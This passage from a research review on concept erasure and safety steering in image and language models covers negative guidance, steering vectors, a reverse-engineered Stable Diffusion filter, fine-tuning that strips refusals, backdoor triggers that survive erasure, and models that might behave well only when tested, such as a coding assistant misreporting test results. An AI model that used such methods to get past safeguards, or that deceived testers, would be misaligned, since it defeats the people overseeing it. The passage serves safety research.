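Negative guidance also works on these models. Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, adapted the safe denoiser, a method for image models that Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025:

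$$\text{safe prediction} = \text{ordinary} + \beta\,(\text{ordinary} - \text{unsafe})$$

In theory, $\beta$ is the odds that the unfinished text came from the unsafe part of the training data. Dynamic Negative Guidance estimates much the same quantity for images. The unsafe prediction is an average over a list of unwanted texts, weighted toward those that better match the text so far.

The weights needed new mathematics. For pictures they come from the bell curve that describes the added noise. Text has no such distances, so Yusuf and colleagues count tokens. If each token survives masking with probability $\alpha$, an unwanted text that agrees with every visible token has the weight

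$$\alpha^{\text{visible tokens}}\,(1-\alpha)^{\text{blanks}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, two visible tokens and two blanks, the weight is $0.6^2 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.058$. Under the strict rule, one visible token that disagrees makes the weight zero, but in practice they use a softened version. They report that the method made unsafe output much rarer while the text stayed fluent, and that 500 to 1,000 unwanted examples were enough.

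Steering vectors also work on masked diffusion language models. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin et al., 2025) found that a refusal direction had the most effect in the early denoising steps and did not reliably transfer to an autoregressive model.

### When words and picture share attention

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are still image diffusion models, but they use a transformer in place of the U-Net. They put text and image tokens into one sequence, where all the tokens attend to one another, instead of feeding the prompt in through cross-attention. A text token's vector therefore changes from block to block and takes in information from the partly denoised image.

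This removes the fixed word vectors that UCE needs. Language models lack them too. In some blocks, text and image share the same weights, so an edit meant to change how the model processes words also changes how it processes the image.

*SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) steers the text tokens' activations instead. It changes the output of each of the 19 FLUX.1 blocks that keep separate weights for text and images. A block's output is its input plus an update. Suppose the input is 3 and the update is 2 with Snoopy in the prompt, and both are 1 without him. The outputs are then 5 and 2. Correcting only the update gives 3 + 1 = 4, because Snoopy is still in the input, while correcting the output gives 2.

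SHIFT needs 20 pairs of prompts for an object. Its strength depends on how similar the prompt is to the concept and on whether a small classifier still detects the concept in the activations. Both checks can work when the prompt never names the concept. On a fast version of FLUX.1, SHIFT reduced the CLIP score of Snoopy pictures from 28.0 to 15.0 and hardly changed the score for Pikachu. Concept Ablation reduced the Snoopy score to 22.5. On the slower version, ESD left the Snoopy score at 26.8.

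CASteer, the earlier method for steering cross-attention, stores a separate vector for every denoising step. Konovalova and colleagues got about the same results by computing their vectors at the first step and reusing them throughout. Nudity detections on the slower version fell from 605 to 156 with vectors from the fast version, and to 152 with vectors computed on the slower version itself.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation*, go further by using one vector for several blocks. They added noise to one block at a time and found that the early blocks set the layout, the middle ones the subject and the late ones fine detail. They therefore take a vector from block 10 of the 24 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and add it to the text tokens in blocks 3 to 10 at every step. The vector points from the unwanted concept to a chosen substitute, for example from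 Van Gogh's style to watercolour. In the table, the celebrity score comes from a face detector, and the style score measures similarity to the unedited picture's style, where 1 means identical. Lower is better for both.

| Method | Celebrity, SD 3.5 | Style, SD 3.5 | Celebrity, FLUX.1 | Style, FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 1 | 0.613 | 1 |
| Negative prompt | 0.034 | 0.180 | 0.532 | 0.217 |
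| Safe Latent Diffusion | 0.029 | 0.271 | 0.433 | 0.234 |
| UCE | – | – | 0.117 | 0.209 |
| ESD | – | – | 0.059 | 0.220 |
| Steering | 0.020 | 0.137 | 0.014 | 0.192 |

A negative prompt removed celebrities from Stable Diffusion 3.5 almost as well as steering did, and failed only on FLUX.1. Li and colleagues argue that prompts have little influence on these models because the models embed concepts so deeply, but distillation seems a likelier cause of the FLUX.1 failure. The developers of FLUX.1 trained the released versions to imitate guided output in a single prediction, so those versions don't make the second prediction that negative guidance normally uses.

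UCE also works better on FLUX.1 than its design would suggest. An adapted version removed most celebrities. Konovalova and colleagues report 173 nudity detections with UCE on the slower version of FLUX.1, close to the 152 with SHIFT. On the fast version the gap was much wider, with 364 for UCE and 105 for SHIFT at its stronger setting. Like other steering methods, neither protects a model whose weights are public.

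### A third variable

Subtracting an unwanted prediction works for both text and images, in both autoregressive and diffusion models. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* applied it to autoregressive text models, and Shakibania and colleagues used negative prompts to apply it to autoregressive image models. Training the subtraction into the weights has also worked for both kinds of image generator and for autoregressive text models, and the method for LLaDA, a diffusion language model, is similar but milder. These techniques don't depend much on the architecture or on whether the model generates images or text, although autoregressive image models need extra care to compare predictions for the same unfinished picture.

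Where UCE works depends on a third variable, how the prompt enters the model. FLUX.1 and the older Stable Diffusion both make images by diffusion, but only Stable Diffusion gives the prompt a fixed, separate pathway. Janus-Pro, which generates images, and Llama, which generates text, both lack such a pathway. UCE's failure on Infinity suggests that a separate pathway is not always enough.

Whether a tester can recover content from inverted starting noise depends on the kind of diffusion. LLaDA starts every answer from the same row of blanks, so the starting point can't encode a particular answer. But a tester can fill in any part of the answer, including the end, and ask LLaDA for the rest. Inpainting is therefore a direct test for LLaDA, though only a loose analogy for Llama.

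One difference seems to come from the modality. Fan and colleagues found that when Janus-Pro apparently could not interpret a prompt, it often drew the same blue sky above a dark silhouette, both before and after erasure. Stable Diffusion also draws something coherent when given random letters. Language models, whether autoregressive or diffusion, can produce gibberish after an edit. A coherent substitute is therefore weak evidence of removal in either kind of image generator, while gibberish from a language model at least shows that the edit did damage.

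The largest differences are in recovery, and there is not yet enough evidence to separate their causes. Zhong and colleagues tested Infinity with adversarial prompts that other researchers had made for diffusion models, and Shakibania and colleagues left testing attacks tailored to their edits for later work. None of these studies of autoregressive images or diffusion text trained an edited model further to see whether the concept returned, or compared it with a model that had never learned the concept. We therefore do not know whether a removed style would return in Janus-Pro as easily as it does in Stable Diffusion, or whether filtering would protect LLaDA as well as it protected the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

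Liquid would be a good model for such a test, because it produces text and pictures with the same weights, one token at a time. Researchers could teach it an invented painter's style and an invented author's style, erase both with the same formula, and count how many examples it needs to relearn each one. They could also check whether the model can still describe the painter's style when it can no longer generate pictures in it.

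## Who is the attacker, and which harms are at stake?

How quickly a model can relearn a style matters only if somebody can train it. Anyone has been able to train Stable Diffusion since August 2022. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) recounts that Stability AI first announced a controlled release for researchers, then released the full model to the public 12 days later. The safety filter was added only three days before the public release.

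### A filter on the user's own computer

The filter checked each finished picture by comparing its CLIP vector with 17 fixed vectors that stood for unwanted concepts. If the similarity to any of them passed a threshold, the user got a black square. The thresholds became stricter if the picture matched any of three more vectors, which stood for children.

The filter's developers published its vectors but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered the exact words for 15 of the 17 vectors by trying likely candidates. All 17 concerned sexual content, so the filter did not check for violence. With one ordinary prompt, explicit pictures got past the filter about half the time, yet it blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool.

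Users could have turned off even a better filter, so Gandikota and colleagues edited the model's weights instead. The alternative, retraining on filtered pictures, took Stability AI about 150,000 hours of graphics card time for Stable Diffusion 2.0. On 4,703 test prompts, the retrained model still produced 417 pictures with exposed body parts, down from 796 for version 1.4. Erasure took much less computing time and built the protection into the file that people download.

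Image researchers assumed early on that attackers have the model's weights because one company had released the weights of one popular model. Nothing about image generation requires that assumption. OpenAI kept DALL·E on its own servers, where it could filter prompts and forbid realistic pictures of public figures.

### Hosted chatbots and downloadable models

Most people first used a language model as a chatbot on a company's servers. The company can check every prompt before the model processes it and every answer before the user sees it. It can also improve both checks after release, so a prompt that defeats the safeguards in March may stop working in April. With open weights, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, anyone can modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

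Attackers can sometimes change a hosted model's weights too. Someone may steal the weights, and some providers let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. Che and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues, who got around GPT-3.5's safeguards by fine-tuning it on as few as 10 examples.

Language model developers have not always tested for tampering, even when they planned to publish the weights. According to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported safety tests for Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include it.

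The omission would matter more today. Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, in October 2026, and Amazon (2026) released those of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo passed 65.4% of Amazon's own unpublished software tasks, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5.5, a closed model of the previous generation, and 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, a current one. If other abilities follow the same pattern, the abilities that providers guard with filters today will be in downloadable models about a generation later.

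Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, the highest rate it measured among open models. That figure describes the model as released, but Mistral also promotes Large 4 as a model organisations can customise and control. Further training has undone refusals in many smaller models. For an open-weight model, the refusal rate after a short round of hostile fine-tuning would be more useful.

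### Harmful pictures and harmful knowledge

An abusive picture of a real person harms that person when someone makes or shares it, whatever viewers learn from it. The danger of a passage about virology depends instead on what it enables a reader to do that they could not have done otherwise.

For image models, the share of test pictures that show the unwanted concept is therefore close to a direct measure of harm. A model that draws the concept a tenth as often makes about a tenth as many harmful pictures from the same requests.

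Accuracy on WMDP-Bio is several steps further from any harm. Suppose a project depends on 20 facts that the user can't check, and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right. The chance that all 20 are right is 12%. An edit that lowers accuracy to 70% reduces that chance to 0.08%, so even partial erasure could be a real obstacle. But if the user can look up the doubtful facts elsewhere, the edit only slows them down.

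A single picture is also usually easier to judge than a single piece of text. A detector can find a logo or a famous face, while O'Brien and colleagues note that rules about dangerous knowledge run into grey areas, because the same facts have good and bad uses. But the image alone doesn't show whether the person in it consented, or whether a court would call an imitation of a style an infringement.

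Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, shows how far the actual harm can be from the threat that erasure researchers had in mind. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have it alter photographs of real people with simple text prompts, without needing the model's weights or any technical skill. Some used it to undress children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

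Erasing people's names would hardly have prevented this, because the users supplied the photographs. A generator can alter a picture of someone even if its training data included no images of them. Similarly, the language models in *Deep Ignorance* could answer questions about biology they had not been trained on when the prompt contained the abstract. The provider would have had to refuse such edits, check the results, or remove the model's ability to draw nudity.

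Regulators in several places have responded:

- In Britain, Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, gave an update on its Grok investigation in October. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) traces the inquiry to widespread reports of sexualised deepfakes of adults and minors. In September, Ofcom had told technology firms that they had only weeks to put measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes in place.
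- In the European Union, a ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, and the European Commission is investigating the Grok case. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules about AI or should enforce those it already has.
- In the United States, the Take It Down Act became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are authentic or synthetic, as Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, explain. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any known identical copies, according to the FTC (2026), which enforces this part.

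The American law deals with pictures after they exist, which is feasible because platforms can automatically match identical copies. This matching fails for an explanation of a laboratory method once somebody rewords it. A takedown rule is therefore a poor model for dangerous text, where the protection has to work before the reader gets the answer.

### A trigger planted before the erasure

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone erases a concept from it. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who ties a meaningless string to a concept and publishes the altered model. A well-meaning third party later erases the concept, checks that prompting with its name no longer produces it, and passes the model on. The attack succeeds if the string still produces the concept.

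Braun and colleagues planted triggers in Stable Diffusion 1.4 with four kinds of access, then applied six erasure methods. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased object, such as a bird or a ship, where guessing would score 10%. The first column of numbers is for the object's name in an untampered model, and the others are for the trigger.

| Erasure | Name, untampered model | Trigger planted through training data | Through text encoder | Through cross-attention | Through whole U-Net |
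|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 19.0 | 83.8 | 9.8 | 92.0 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 14.8 | 47.7 | 8.5 | 38.0 | 70.8 |
| MACE | 15.1 | 64.5 | 13.0 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
| RECE | 10.9 | 92.7 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 94.4 |
| Receler | 14.3 | 39.1 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 34.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28.5 | 28.4 | 82.8 | 44.1 | 61.6 |

Where each edit acts explains much of the pattern. A trigger in the text encoder gets nearly the same encoding as the object's name, so an edit to the U-Net, which comes after the encoder, suppresses both. AdvUnlearn edits the encoder and leaves the U-Net able to draw the object, and the same trigger works against it 82.8% of the time. RECE's search for leftover vectors finds the trigger that UCE misses in the cross-attention layers, but not one spread through the whole U-Net. Receler resists triggers best on average, but it also makes the model worse at drawing other objects.

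The problem also appears in FLUX.1, a newer model. In a smaller test, 245 nudity detections remained after UCE erasure in the untampered model, compared with 702 in the model with a deeply planted trigger.

Usually the developer decides what to erase and releases only the result, so an outsider has no chance to plant a trigger beforehand. The attacker would have to be an insider or someone further up the supply chain. An attacker who already has the unerased model can also keep using it, so the trigger is useful mainly for generating the concept through someone else's service, where the operator has downloaded the model and erased the concept from it. This is plausible for image generators because people often build on models shared by strangers. A company that builds a chatbot on downloaded weights is in a similar position.

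An attacker can poison the training data without access to the model, but in the experiment 1% of the picture and caption pairs were poisoned. In a collection of five billion pictures, like the one used for Stable Diffusion, 1% would be 50 million. A smaller share might be enough, because the trigger appears nowhere else in the data.

The experiment is useful as a test even if the attacker seems far-fetched. Braun and colleagues suggest that developers plant their own triggers and check whether an erasure removes them. After UCE, a trigger still produces the erased object 94.2% of the time, so the edited model can evidently still draw it. This is good evidence of avoidance, although planting the trigger may have strengthened the concept somewhat.

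A defender has some chance of detecting the trigger. Monitoring the model's activations scored a prompt with the trigger as more suspicious than a clean one about 90% of the time. Comparing the model's weights with those of a clean copy easily exposed triggers in the cross-attention layers, but those in the text encoder and the whole U-Net were harder to spot.

For language models, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* that nobody can find a well-made backdoor trigger without knowing what it is for. Countless harmless phrases, such as a request to answer in Spanish, also change an ordinary model's behaviour, and a search for anything unusual would turn up all of them. Someone erasing a concept from an image model at least knows which concept to look for.

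Knowing what a trigger does may not be enough to find it. Hughes and colleagues planted triggers that switched off a model's refusals, then searched for them knowing what they did. A standard prompt search and a variant designed around the model's refusal direction found other inputs that switched off refusals, but never the planted trigger. A method that also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights behind refusal found the trigger 42% of the time.

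Experiments that install triggers in models may also be unrealistic. Researchers usually install the triggers by fine-tuning with little compute, which often leaves a model easier to manipulate in general, and a company that tested such a model would probably not deploy it.

### Dispositions have no name to erase

Alignment researchers also worry about how a model is disposed to behave, for example whether it deceives its users. Van Gogh's paintings are a known set, and classifiers recognise his style tolerably well, but deception has no comparable set of examples or classifier. If a coding assistant reports that all the tests passed, the sentence may be true, mistaken or deceptive, and no classifier can distinguish these cases from the words alone. Distinguishing them requires knowing what happened in the tests and what information the model had when it wrote the report.

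One could still argue that concept erasure is strong evidence about dispositions, because it is the easier problem. The developer knows the target, has examples of it and can measure the result, yet the usual check can be badly wrong. After erasure with RECE, a tampered model drew the erased object only 11.7% of the time when the prompt named it, which is close to chance, but 94.4% of the time when the prompt contained the trigger. A developer who trains a language model until it stops deceiving testers also has only good behaviour on inputs someone thought to try as evidence, and a much less reliable way to score it. Fine-tuning has left suppressed material in place in both image and language models, so it would be odd to assume that dispositions are an exception.

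Removing the concept is the wrong goal for deception, because a useful assistant needs it to recognise a scam, explain a bluff in poker and write a novel with a liar in it. The developer wants a model that could deceive but doesn't, which image research calls avoidance. An embedding that makes an image model generate churches again shows that an attempt to remove the concept failed, but a prompt that gets a language model to write a convincing lie for a story doesn't show a failure.

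Experiments with further training are also much less informative about dispositions such as deception than about knowledge. If a model answers hard biology questions again after a few training steps on unrelated papers, the facts must still have been in the model. But a model that deceives people after a few steps on deceptive examples may have had the disposition all along or just learned it, because deception requires no rare facts. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that a similar difference between knowledge and propensities explains when data filtering works.

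Deception also differs in that there may be no attacker. Recovery experiments measure what an outsider can get out of a model, but the worry with deception is that a model might behave well during tests and differently in use without anyone trying to make it do so. The closest parallel in the erasure literature is planted triggers, but in those cases a person chose the trigger condition and built it into the model.

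The objections are convincing about recovery rates, because a figure such as 94.4% for erased objects is no evidence of how often a suppressed tendency to deceive would return. The objections are much weaker against the point about testing, which assumes only that training can change a model's behaviour on the tested inputs without changing it elsewhere.

Hughes and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because their triggers changed models' dispositions rather than their knowledge. Some triggers switched off refusals, and others made the model's answers more negative or positive. The researchers compared the strength of the refusal direction in six language models with and without a trigger. In three of them, the direction was slightly weaker in the middle layers with the trigger, but the difference was too small to be useful for detection. Steering directions can track a trait while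 the model is showing it, but this result suggests that they may miss a trait that appears only under certain conditions.

The changed behaviour also spread further than erasures usually do. A trigger trained on one set of harmful requests switched off refusals on three other sets. Another trigger, which made a model label code as safe, made it label unrelated things as safe too. In concept erasure, by contrast, editing one word often leaves the model able to produce the concept from its synonyms. It may therefore be easier to instil a disposition broadly than to erase a concept. That would help with training honest behaviour, but it would also mean that a small amount of bad training data could affect behaviour broadly.

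All these triggers were words or styles of writing. Hughes and colleagues think this underestimates newer models, which are increasingly able to recognise their situation. The trigger could then be a situation, such as the absence of any sign of a test, and a search through the vocabulary would not find it.
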